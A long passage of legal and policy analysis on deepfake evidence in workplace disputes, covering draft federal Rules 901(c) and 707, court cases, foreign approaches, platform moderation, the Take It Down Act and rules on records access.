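Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, asked how anyone could make the first showing if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty but suggested that the opponent could point to signs outside the content, such as which device the item came from or where it appeared among genuine items.

Furman thought the first showing might be fairly easy, and gave the example of a defendant who swears that he isn't the person in a video. Capra replied that a judge would have to find such evidence sufficient, and that a simple claim of a deepfake wouldn't be enough. The draft doesn't specify whether a sworn denial counts as more than a simple claim.

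If it is enough for Reyes to swear that he never left the voicemail, almost any opponent can take the first step, and the draft would invite routine challenges to genuine recordings. But if a sworn denial isn't enough, an innocent person may have nothing better to offer, because a good clone has no noticeable flaws, the original is on the accuser's phone, and an expert can cost more than the case is worth.

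People who fail at the first step lose only the judge's stricter test. During the lawsuit they can still demand the original file, question the accuser under oath, and deny the words in front of the jury. But the argument for the draft is that jurors are bad at spotting deepfakes, so relying on jurors gives little protection to the people with the least money. A sensible compromise would be to accept a sworn denial together with one specific, checkable fact. Reyes might show that he was on a flight when the call came in, or identify the recorded meeting from which someone could have copied his voice.

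Another weakness of the draft for workplace disputes is that it covers only fabrication by generative AI. It does not cover evidence faked by renaming a contact, editing a screenshot by hand or hiring a mimic. In *Rossbach*, the hospital had overwhelming proof that a nurse's text messages were fake, but no evidence that AI had made them.

Furman raised the possibility of a rule covering every kind of fake, which would also remove the need to define generative AI. Capra had reservations because a broader rule would disturb settled law on matters such as social media posts. But the broader rule would suit employment cases better, since the accused usually can't know which tool a forger used.

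### Why the committee is waiting

The committee decided in May that no amendment was needed for now, mainly because few courts have dealt with deepfakes. Only fifteen of the judges who answered its survey had seen a challenge. The committee wants to keep a finished draft in reserve so that it can act quickly if that changes. It had taken the same position in 2025, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*.

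Some members doubt the rule will ever be needed. They argued that courts have long dealt with forged signatures and edited photographs, and that anyone who offers a deepfake as genuine commits a crime. Shapiro added that the rule could encourage last-minute claims of fakery, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. She also doubted that judges would be much better than jurors at recognizing fakes.

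Furman replied that AI fakes differ from older forgeries because they are very easy to make and very hard to detect, and because juries find it difficult to disregard a recording of someone doing something terrible. The federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish the draft to get ahead of the problem. Rulemaking is so slow that the draft couldn't have taken effect before December 1, 2028, even if the committee had published it in the summer of 2026.

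The small number of known cases is weak evidence that the problem is small, because successful forgeries go uncounted. A better argument for waiting is that judges can already do part of what the draft proposes. In a survey, 82% of judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge said they would require some initial showing before considering one. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes that merely calling evidence a "deepfake" will achieve nothing in most federal courtrooms.

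The second step, however, raises the standard of proof above the one in Rule 901(a), so judges can't comfortably adopt it on their own. A narrow majority of the same judges favored amending the rules.

### The rival proposals

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a law and computer science professor, proposed a rule with a similar first step but a different second one. If the opponent showed that a jury could reasonably find AI fabrication, the proponent would have to show that the item's value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect on the opponent. *The End of Reality?* (2025), from NAPCO, an association of court leaders, quotes the proposed text.

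That test could give different results from the committee's. Suppose the judge thinks Keller's voicemail is 60% likely to be genuine, but it is so inflammatory that jurors might ignore everything else. The judge could exclude it under the Grimm and Grossman wording but not under draft Rule 901(c), unless Rule 403 applied. Conversely, the judge might admit a dull recording that is 40% likely to be genuine under their wording, because it would do little harm.

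Grimm and Grossman want to settle these disputes before trial. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the parties would flag a doubtful recording at their first planning conferences, exchange expert reports and present corroborating evidence at a hearing. The firm says the judge would then decide whether the recording is more likely than not authentic, which brings the proposal closer to the committee's draft.

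Rebecca Delfino, a law professor in Los Angeles, would go further and have judges decide authenticity instead of juries. In *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, she told Law360 that studies were beginning to show that jurors can't really detect deepfakes, and that the committee's decision to wait would leave judges without better tools for at least three to five years. She also sent the committee a revised proposal, arguing that witness testimony and metadata checks may not detect AI manipulation (Delfino, 2025).

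Her criticism of juries is fair, but legal training made no difference in Wang and colleagues' study, so a judge who only watches or listens has no advantage over jurors. The argument for letting judges decide is that they can demand the original, read an expert's report before the jury hears anything, and gain experience from one case to the next.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in 2020 that courts, by contrast, already have the tools they need, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still thinks so. *Peterson* and *Lee* support her view when a claim of fakery is baseless, but they don't help an opponent who has real evidence that a recording is fake and wants to stop a jury from hearing it.

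### Draft Rule 707 and a detector's result

The company might respond to Keller's voicemail with a printout from a detection program that rates the recording 93% likely to be synthetic. Draft Rule 901(c) doesn't apply to the printout, because nobody disputes that AI produced it. The committee drafted another rule, Rule 707, for acknowledged AI output like this, where the question is whether the program is reliable.

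Expert testimony in federal court must satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The committee that drafted Rule 707 worries that a party could avoid these requirements by presenting a program's output without an expert. For example, a company's personnel manager could testify that she uploaded a voicemail to a program and printed its answer, without knowing how the program works. Under the draft rule, the company would have to show that the answer meets the same requirements as an expert's opinion.

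The May 2026 version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The draft note lists what a judge would usually consider, including whether the training data were representative, whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether the other side had access to it.

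Many detectors would struggle to satisfy that list, especially if the item is a short, compressed voicemail. Under the draft note, a judge should also usually exclude a system's results if nobody can explain how it reaches them, unless testing shows few errors. Nobody can explain how most trained detectors reach their results, so whether those results are admitted would depend on the testing.

Until such a rule exists, a party can try to authenticate evidence under Rule 901(b)(9) by showing that a process or system produces an accurate result, which is a lower threshold. Some scholars want to abolish that provision, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines how federal courts applied it between January 2020 and April 2026. Under the draft note's less drastic approach, satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) would not be enough to admit AI output that Rule 707 covers.

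An earlier version of Rule 707 went out for public comment in August 2025. Of 59 written comments, three supported it without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. Critics objected that the term "machine-generated" was too broad and that the rule might make it easier to use AI output without an expert. The committee rewrote the draft in response, but held it back to get more advice.

### The October 2026 meeting

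The committee scheduled its next meeting for October 15, 2026, in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). It planned to spend the morning hearing from AI specialists and lawyers who handle disputed evidence, and the afternoon discussing both drafts. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the meeting's purpose as deciding whether the two rules are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable.

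The day after the scheduled meeting, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could cause problems for US courts. If the companies that build AI systems can't reliably identify what those systems produce, a judge applying draft Rule 901(c) would have to rely mostly on evidence about the file's history.

No outlet appears to have reported a vote on either draft. The clearest report on their status, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing the prominent project" and attributes the difficulty to the burden on lawyers, the pace of the technology and disagreement about how to define AI.

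Neither draft is now open for comment. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) includes only two evidence rules, 104 and 902, with comments due by February 15, 2027. The amended Rule 104(a) would state that the more-likely-than-not standard applies unless another rule provides otherwise. Rule 901(a) sets its own lower standard, so Keller's task would probably stay the same. The change to Rule 902 concerns records of Indian tribes. If the committee published draft Rule 901(c) in the summer of 2027, it would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest under the same timetable.

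### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

A California judge handled the best-known courtroom deepfake under existing rules. The plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, had no lawyer. They asked the court to rule in their favor without a trial and filed videos, photos and messages in support.

Exhibit 6C, a video, supposedly showed a witness giving her account. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman's voice was monotone, her face was fuzzy, and she twitched and repeated her movements, according to My Construction Expert's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm*. The witness was a real person who also appeared in another, seemingly genuine exhibit, so the judge could compare the two.

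Before dismissing the case, Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to explain the exhibits and gave them a hearing, so she didn't rely on her own impression alone. Their explanation hurt their case. The metadata of another suspicious video listed an iPhone 6 as the recording device, but the plaintiffs' account of how they made the video depended on features that Apple introduced with the iPhone 15, about nine years later.

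The judge concluded that the plaintiffs had knowingly submitted AI-generated videos as real testimony. She considered a fine and a referral to prosecutors, but on September 9, 2025, she dismissed the whole case and barred them from refiling it. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected AI without proving it. She refused in November.

The dismissal in *Mendones* was much harsher than excluding an exhibit, because it also threw out any genuine complaint the plaintiffs had about their housing. Judge Kolakowski based it on the court's power to punish abuse of its process, not on the rules of authentication. A court can use that power only if the judge or the other side notices something wrong. The videos in this case were crude, and better ones would have given her no reason to ask for the explanation that exposed the fabrication.

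As in *Rossbach*, the decisive evidence was that the file conflicted with the account of where it came from. An employer can check for the same conflict by asking someone how they obtained a recording before telling them what its metadata show.

### Prison for lying to a tribunal

In a British case, Damilare Ajao, a former employee of Commerzbank in London, told an employment tribunal that a colleague had sexually harassed and assaulted him. The tribunal found that he had made up the allegations. The bank then brought proceedings for contempt of court, and in 2024 the High Court sent him to prison for 20 months.

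*Commerzbank v. Ajao* was about false statements, and nobody accused Ajao of forging evidence with AI. But under the same law, someone who signed a witness statement to a tribunal vouching for a cloned voicemail could be in contempt if they knew the statement was false, even if they hadn't made the clone.

The case offers some support for the view of some US committee members that criminal law already discourages deepfakes, but the deterrent has limits. Contempt requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the person lied, and losing a claim is far from enough to prove that. The case also depended on a bank having the money and determination to pursue a former employee through a second court. An employee whose employer forged the evidence would find it much harder to do the same. And if employers threatened contempt whenever a complaint failed, people with true complaints might not risk making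 them.

### Louisiana, California and Canada

Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before offering it to a civil court. A lawyer who offers evidence that they know, or should have known, is false or artificially manipulated violates the rule unless they disclose this, and the court can treat the violation as contempt.

Because Louisiana's rule includes the words "should have known," carelessness alone could violate it. The penalty against the nurse's lawyer in *Rossbach* required a finding of bad faith. Keller's lawyer would be unwise to offer her voicemail in Louisiana without first hearing it on her phone and asking for the call record.

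But the duty doesn't apply to people who represent themselves, like the plaintiffs in *Mendones*. Heaton and colleagues write that there are no confirmed cases of lawyers knowingly submitting AI-generated evidence, so the duty should mainly catch clients who deceive their own lawyers. It could do that well because the lawyer is often the first person who can demand the original.

California has moved more slowly. In 2025 its legislature passed SB 11, which would have required the Judicial Council, the state courts' rulemaking body, to review AI's effect on evidence and develop any necessary rules by January 1, 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October. The council already had a task force studying AI in the courts. State judges across the country can also consult two bench cards, short practical guides produced jointly by Thomson Reuters and the National Center for State Courts.

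Canada has chosen non-binding guidance instead of new rules. The Canadian Judicial Council, made up of the country's chief justices and associate chief justices, released updated guidelines in October 2026 to help federally appointed judges with AI tools and deepfakes (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). Kyla Lee writes in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026) that the guidelines explain how existing principles apply now that convincing fake footage is cheap and easy to make.

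Canadian law starts from almost the same point as Rule 901(a). Under the Canada Evidence Act, the person offering an electronic document needs evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is what it appears to be. Under the new guidelines, judges should decide claims of fakery based on the rest of the evidence, neither accepting them just because the technology exists nor dismissing them without consideration.

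The guidelines refer to two Ontario decisions from 2025, *R. v. Medow* and *R. v. Cheng*. In *Medow*, the judge acknowledged that deepfakes exist and are improving, but found no support for claims that someone had manipulated police body camera footage. An American judge relying on *Peterson* and *Lee* would probably have reached the same result.

Guidance is much quicker to revise than a federal rule, which suits a technology that changes every year, but it can't raise the standard of proof. A Canadian judge who has real doubts about a recording that just meets the threshold will usually admit it and give it little weight. This works well when a judge decides the whole case, but less well before a jury. Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules*, reports that lawyers expect both more deepfakes and more accusations that real evidence is fake.

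### Arbitration and employment tribunals

Many workplace disputes go to an arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. Union contracts usually require this for disciplinary disputes, and many other US employees have signed agreements to arbitrate claims against their employer. Keller might be able to avoid arbitration because a 2022 federal law lets people who allege sexual harassment go to court even if they signed such an agreement.

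Arbitrators generally don't have to follow the formal rules of evidence. They decide what is relevant and how much weight to give it, and many admit a doubtful item "for what it's worth". One practical reason is that, under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award if the arbitrator refused to hear important evidence, but it almost never sets one aside because the arbitrator believed weak evidence.

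The gatekeeping debate is therefore mostly irrelevant in arbitration. The arbitrator will hear the voicemail either way, so the party contesting it should focus on arguing that it deserves no weight. If Reyes's union is challenging his dismissal, it can point out that the employer never obtained the original, that nobody checked the phone company's records, or that Keller has given different accounts of how the call came in. In a just-cause case the employer has to prove the misconduct, so serious doubt about the recording helps Reyes even if he can't show that it is fake.

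Technical records can be harder to get in arbitration than in court. Arbitrators can order witnesses to appear and bring documents, but many courts don't allow them to demand documents from outsiders, such as a phone company, before the hearing. The parties should ask early for a separate hearing date to receive those records.

Undoing an arbitration award after discovering a forgery is also difficult. A court can set aside an award obtained by fraud, but it usually requires the losing side to prove the fraud by clear and convincing evidence and show that it couldn't have found it earlier with reasonable care. The deadline is normally three months. Someone who suspects a fake should therefore say so and ask for the original during the arbitration, even if they can't yet prove it.

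British employment tribunals aren't bound by the courts' rules on admissibility. They routinely admit screenshots and recordings, including many that employees made secretly. In *Amwell View School v. Dogherty* (2006), an employee had secretly recorded her own disciplinary proceedings. The Employment Appeal Tribunal allowed her to use the recordings of the parts she had attended, but not of the panel's private discussion.

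A tribunal can order a party to hand over the original file, and can strike out a claim or defense for serious enough misconduct. It doesn't have to go as far as Judge Kolakowski did in *Mendones*. In the Addison Lee case, where a manager forged an email, the judge let the company keep its defense but counted the forgery against its witnesses. The company had admitted the forgery before the hearing, unlike the *Mendones* plaintiffs, who kept defending their videos.

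The importance of authenticity in a British tribunal also depends on the claim. If Reyes claims unfair dismissal, the tribunal asks whether the employer reasonably believed that he left the voicemail. If he claims wrongful dismissal, because the employer fired him without the notice his contract required, the tribunal must decide for itself whether he left it. He could lose the first claim and win the second on the same recording. Compensation for wrongful dismissal is usually limited to pay and benefits for the notice period, so his award would be modest even if someone else had forged the voicemail.

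## What online platforms should do with disputed material

A platform may have only hours to decide whether strangers should hear a disputed voicemail, while a court can take months to decide whether it is real. Keller might post the threatening voicemail publicly and name Reyes because her employer ignored her complaint, or a colleague might post a cloned voicemail to get Reyes fired. In both cases, the platform has only an audio file, a name and a caption to go on.

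Public networks such as Instagram, Reddit and X can spread an accusation before anyone investigates it. Email, messaging and workplace chat services usually reach fewer people, but they may hold the records needed to establish who sent what. Public networks therefore mainly need good rules about what they show, while the other services need good rules about which records they keep and who can get them.

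### What a public network can do

Removing the voicemail helps Reyes most if it is a clone, but only on that network and from then on. The Pikesville clip was on social media about half an hour after two teachers received it, so even a same-day review might have come too late to contain it. If the voicemail is genuine, removal silences Keller and may lead readers to think she lied.

A network can instead stop recommending the post while letting anyone with the link open it. This does little for Reyes if the accusation is false, because Reyes's job depends far more on a few dozen colleagues, who will send each other the link, than on the strangers who no longer see the post. If Keller is telling the truth, she keeps her post but may never learn why so few people are reading it.

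Leaving the post alone gives Keller a full hearing if she is telling the truth. If she isn't, Reyes has to respond to a recording that sounds like him, and his response will probably reach far fewer people than the recording did.

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Labels look like a good compromise, but fact-checkers had already established that those headlines were false, which nobody has done for a disputed voicemail.

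A label that reads only "AI-generated" can mislead. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi found that the label made people rate headlines as less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third the size of the effect of a "false" label. If Keller had used AI only to remove background noise, an "AI-generated" label would unfairly weaken a true complaint.

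Even a correct label may not protect Reyes. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession after a specific warning that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning. A manager who has heard a fake recording of Reyes making a threat may likewise still be influenced by it after being told it is fake.

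Labels also tend to arrive late. On X, users can write corrections called Community Notes, which appear under a post once enough people who usually disagree rate them helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) estimated that a note cut later reposts by almost half. It cut reposts over a post's whole life by only a little over a tenth, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

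When a named private person disputes an accusation, the network's best first step is probably to stop recommending the post, add a label such as "The person named here says this recording is fake", and set a date to review both measures. That wording attributes the denial to Reyes without endorsing it. The label still helps a guilty Reyes cast doubt on real evidence, so the network should ask him for a specific reason before adding the label. Removal makes sense if the network finds good evidence of fabrication, or if the post would be harmful even if genuine, for example because it includes a home address. In every case, the network should keep the original upload and its account records, since a court may need them.

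### The platforms' own rules

The large networks have mostly moved toward labels. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in 2024 that it would label AI content and stop removing videos merely because someone had manipulated them. It still removes posts that break its other rules, such as its rules against bullying. In 2025 it began replacing professional fact-checkers in the United States with user-written notes like X's.

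YouTube's procedure fits Reyes's situation better. Since 2024, people have been able to ask YouTube to remove AI-made content that imitates their face or voice. YouTube considers whether the uploader disclosed the use of AI, whether viewers can identify the person and whether the content is parody, and it normally gives the uploader 48 hours to respond. TikTok's guidelines require labels on realistic AI content and bar the use of a private adult's likeness without permission.

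These rules help only if the network accepts that the item is synthetic. Reyes would have to persuade a moderator who has never heard his real voice. The networks also revise their rules often, so he should read the current version before filing a request.

### The food-delivery whistleblower

One hoax shows how little evidence a platform may have when judging a disputed post. On January 2, 2026, a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a long confession, supposedly by a software engineer at an unnamed food-delivery app. The post claimed that the company gave drivers a "desperation score" and stopped offering well-paid orders to those who accepted bad ones. It received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X had more than 36 million views, according to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*.

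Platformer's founder, Casey Newton, contacted the author, who sent him a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next morning, an 18-page technical report marked "Confidential". The report supported every claim in the post, including some that didn't belong in a technical paper, but Newton admits it fooled him at first. He became suspicious after the author pressed him by saying other reporters had the document too, and then couldn't suggest a colleague to talk to. Newton uploaded the badge photo to Google's Gemini, which detected Google's watermark. When he asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the author said goodbye and later deleted the Signal account.

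The viral Reddit post contained only text, so checking it for watermarks or Content Credentials would have found nothing. Its author privately sent AI-made documents to a reporter after the post had already spread, though people sometimes describe the post as resting on them. The watermark proves only that Google's AI made or edited the badge. A former ridesharing engineer found mistakes in the report, which is good evidence that it was fake but doesn't show how the author wrote it. Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* quotes The Verge's conclusion that the post itself was "most likely AI-generated", which relied partly on free AI-text detectors.

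Removing the post on the first day would have been hard to justify, because a real whistleblower would probably also use a new account, hide their name and refuse to identify colleagues. A label saying that nobody had verified the claims would have done little harm to a truthful author.

The companies could defend themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, had publicly condemned the practices before Platformer exposed the hoax. A DoorDash executive told Axios that the company wanted readers to know the post wasn't about it (*DoorDash responds to AI hoax*, 2026). Reyes has no communications department, and a public denial would tell more people about the accusation.

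Corrections didn't reach everyone. According to Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam*, The Verge's debunking linked to an earlier Verge item that still asked readers which company they thought the post was about. A platform that learns a post is false should notify the people who shared it, since they are unlikely to check it again.

### The Take It Down Act

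US law leaves most decisions about disputed material to the platforms. Intimate images are the main exception. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a crime to publish them without consent in many circumstances, and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. The act covers both real images and "digital forgeries", meaning realistic images made or altered with AI or other software.

The removal process works as follows:

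1. The person shown, or someone they authorize, sends a signed request. It must say where the image is, give contact details and briefly state a good-faith belief that the person did not consent to its publication.
2. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving a valid request.
3. Within the same 48 hours, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies it knows about.

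The law protects the person whether the image is real or fake, so they don't have to prove it is fake.

The duty applies to sites and apps that serve the public and mainly host users' content, including messaging services but not email. A company's internal chat system probably falls outside it too, because it serves staff rather than the public. The act also doesn't cover Keller's texts, a cloned voicemail or the Pikesville recording, because none is an intimate image. Reyes would have to rely on a network's own rules or a defamation claim.

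Employees sometimes need to send an intimate image to the personnel department as evidence. The act's criminal provisions exempt people who share one reasonably and in good faith to report unlawful content or unwelcome conduct. Someone who knowingly sends a forgery to frame a colleague could not honestly claim that exemption.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the platforms' duties on May 19, 2026, and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). A platform can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. It told the companies that they appeared to be violating the act, but according to its letter template, this was not a formal finding.

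Federal prosecutors have used the law's criminal provisions. CyberScoop reports that the first conviction came before the platforms' compliance deadline, when an Ohio man, James Strahler, pleaded guilty to using AI-made nudes in a harassment campaign against at least six women. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). Neither action penalized a mainstream network for missing the 48-hour removal deadline. In September, the FTC was still asking the public to report platforms that missed it (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

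### Fast removal and false reports

The best evidence for a legal deadline comes from an experiment on X, described in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026). Qiwei Li and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-made nudes of people who don't exist, then reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's own policy on nonconsensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others in three weeks. The experiment covered one network and took place before the new deadline applied, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

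Reyes often couldn't use copyright law himself, because he wouldn't own the rights to a picture someone else made of him. The new act covers such cases. X's *US Take It Down Act* now offers a separate form, open to people without an account, and commits X to removing violating images within 48 hours.

Speed matters because more colleagues can see the image every hour it stays up. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* adds that victims fear the image will appear whenever someone, such as a future employer, looks them up. But the article warns that the act invites abuse. The act doesn't require platforms to let the person who posted an image appeal, and it has no penalty for bad-faith removal requests. A platform also risks a fine if it wrongly keeps an image up, but is generally immune if it removes a lawful one in good faith.

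The law firm ZwillGen thinks platforms must still make some assessment before they remove anything, but notes that the act gives little guidance on what evidence to consider. Consent can be complicated because someone may have agreed to one use of a picture but not another, or withdrawn consent later. The digital rights group EFF warns that platforms might abandon encryption to monitor private messages, which would expose far more people than the act protects.

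The threshold calculation for dismissals also applies to removal requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving a nonconsensual image up does ten times as much harm as wrongly removing a lawful one. Removal then has the lower expected harm whenever the request has more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being justified. For a written accusation, where wrongful removal could silence a genuine complaint, the two harms might be equal and the threshold would be 50%. This supports a short removal deadline for intimate images but not for everything an accused person disputes.

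Removing a post does little damage to evidence if copies survive. Suppose a manager sends an employee a nude photo of himself, and she posts it to expose him. He could probably have the post removed, although it shows his misconduct. She would still have his message on her phone, which is better evidence than the post. But the evidence could be lost if she loses the phone and the platform has deleted its copy.

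Platforms can reduce the harm from false reports without missing the deadline. They can tell the person who posted the image why it was removed, keep a restricted copy where the law allows, and restore the image if the request proves false. The FTC's guidance recommends telling the person who requested removal what happened, but doesn't mention the person who posted the image. It also suggests sharing hashes of removed images so that other platforms can block them. Sharing hashes spares victims from reporting the same image repeatedly, but it could also spread a wrongful removal to other platforms, so a platform that restores an image should also withdraw its hash.

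Techdirt calls on platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they reject and how many removals they reverse. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can tell how common false reports are.

### Reasons and appeals in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online services since February 2024, provides much more for the person whose post is removed. US copyright law falls in between.

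| | Take It Down Act | US copyright law | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for removal | 48 hours | Promptly | No fixed number of hours |
| Reasons for the person who posted | Not required | Notice of the removal | A specific explanation |
| Way to contest removal | None required | Counter-notice, which usually restores the item in 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues | Free complaint to the platform for at least six months, then an outside dispute body |
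| False requests | No penalty in the act | Liability for knowing misrepresentation | Platforms must suspend people who repeatedly make clearly unfounded requests |

The EU act requires the explanation to state the facts the platform relied on, the rule it applied and whether it used automated tools. Platforms must also explain when they reduce a post's reach, so Keller would normally learn that the network had stopped recommending hers. Staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which can't be fully automated. Reyes can use the same complaint system if the network refuses to remove the voicemail. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules but must still give reasons.

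These rights are limited because the outside body's decision doesn't bind the platform and may take up to 90 days, by which time Reyes could have lost his job. A fair hearing about a post also can't produce evidence that the platform never had. Platforms should remove intimate images first and hear the appeal afterward, which would combine the American deadline with the European procedure.

### How long services keep records

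A messaging service can help only if it still has the relevant records. Employers control how long their own chat and email systems keep messages, but outside services set their own limits. The companies' published policies differ widely:

- WhatsApp normally deletes a message from its servers once it has delivered it, and keeps an undelivered one in encrypted form for up to 30 days.
- Signal says that the only records it can give a court about an account are when the user created it and when it last connected.
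- Slack deletes messages and files more than a year old from workspaces on its free plan.
- Google gives a company's administrator 25 days to recover an email after the user permanently deletes it.

A federal rule has long required US phone carriers to keep billing records of toll calls for 18 months. Those records could show whether a number called Keller on the night of the voicemail.

Under federal law, a provider that receives a preservation request from a government agency, such as the police, must keep the records it already has for 90 days, and the agency can renew the request for another 90. The police don't need a warrant to make this request, but they do need legal authority to see the records. Keller therefore has a good reason to report a threat promptly, and Reyes, if innocent, has a good reason to ask the police to preserve records too.

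An employer or employee can send a provider a preservation letter, but a provider that isn't part of the dispute can usually ignore it unless a court orders otherwise. A letter to the other side is more useful because once either side can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must keep relevant evidence, and a court can penalize it for destroying that evidence.

### Why providers refuse to hand over messages

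The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, generally forbids companies that offer messaging to the public from disclosing what people wrote. It has exceptions for police with a warrant and for disclosures the sender or recipient consents to, but none for a subpoena in a private lawsuit. If Reyes sued and subpoenaed Google for the emails of a colleague he suspected, Google could refuse, however important the emails were.

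In 2024 a California appeals court took a narrower view, reasoning that the law didn't protect content that Snap and Meta could use for their own business purposes. The state's supreme court agreed to review the decision, so litigants should check the outcome before relying on the appeals court's ruling.

The law can put innocent people at a disadvantage, because the police can get messages that the accused can't. But without it, anyone could sue to read a stranger's private messages. Courts usually avoid the problem by ordering the people in the lawsuit to produce their own messages. A judge can order Keller to download her account and hand over the relevant conversation, and penalize her if she refuses.

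### What an accused employee can still obtain

Reyes can start without a lawyer, because most large services let users download their own data, often including messages, sign-in times and internet addresses. The sign-in history is especially useful because he can't easily edit it. A login from a device he has never owned would give the investigator something specific to check. He should download the data in front of the investigator, or hand over the original archive rather than a screenshot.

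He can also ask Keller to consent to disclosure. Her consent lets a provider release messages she sent or received but might not require it to, so it is usually quicker for her to download them herself.

Information about an account has less protection than the messages in it. In a lawsuit, Reyes can subpoena a provider for the name, payment details and internet addresses behind an account. If an anonymous account posted the cloned voicemail, he could sue the unknown person and ask the court for permission to identify them. Many courts first require him to try to notify the person and to show some evidence for his claim, because the Constitution protects anonymous speech. The network might then supply an internet address, and Reyes could subpoena the internet provider to find out which customer was using it. Either company may have deleted its records by then, and the address may lead only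 to a café or a service that hides users' locations.

In the EU and the UK, Reyes has a cheaper option because data protection law lets him ask his employer and the platforms for the personal information they hold about him, normally free and within a month. The employer might have to give him its notes on the complaint, a copy of the voicemail, and any emails that discuss him, though it can withhold some material to protect other people. An English court can also order a company that was innocently involved in wrongdoing to identify the person responsible.
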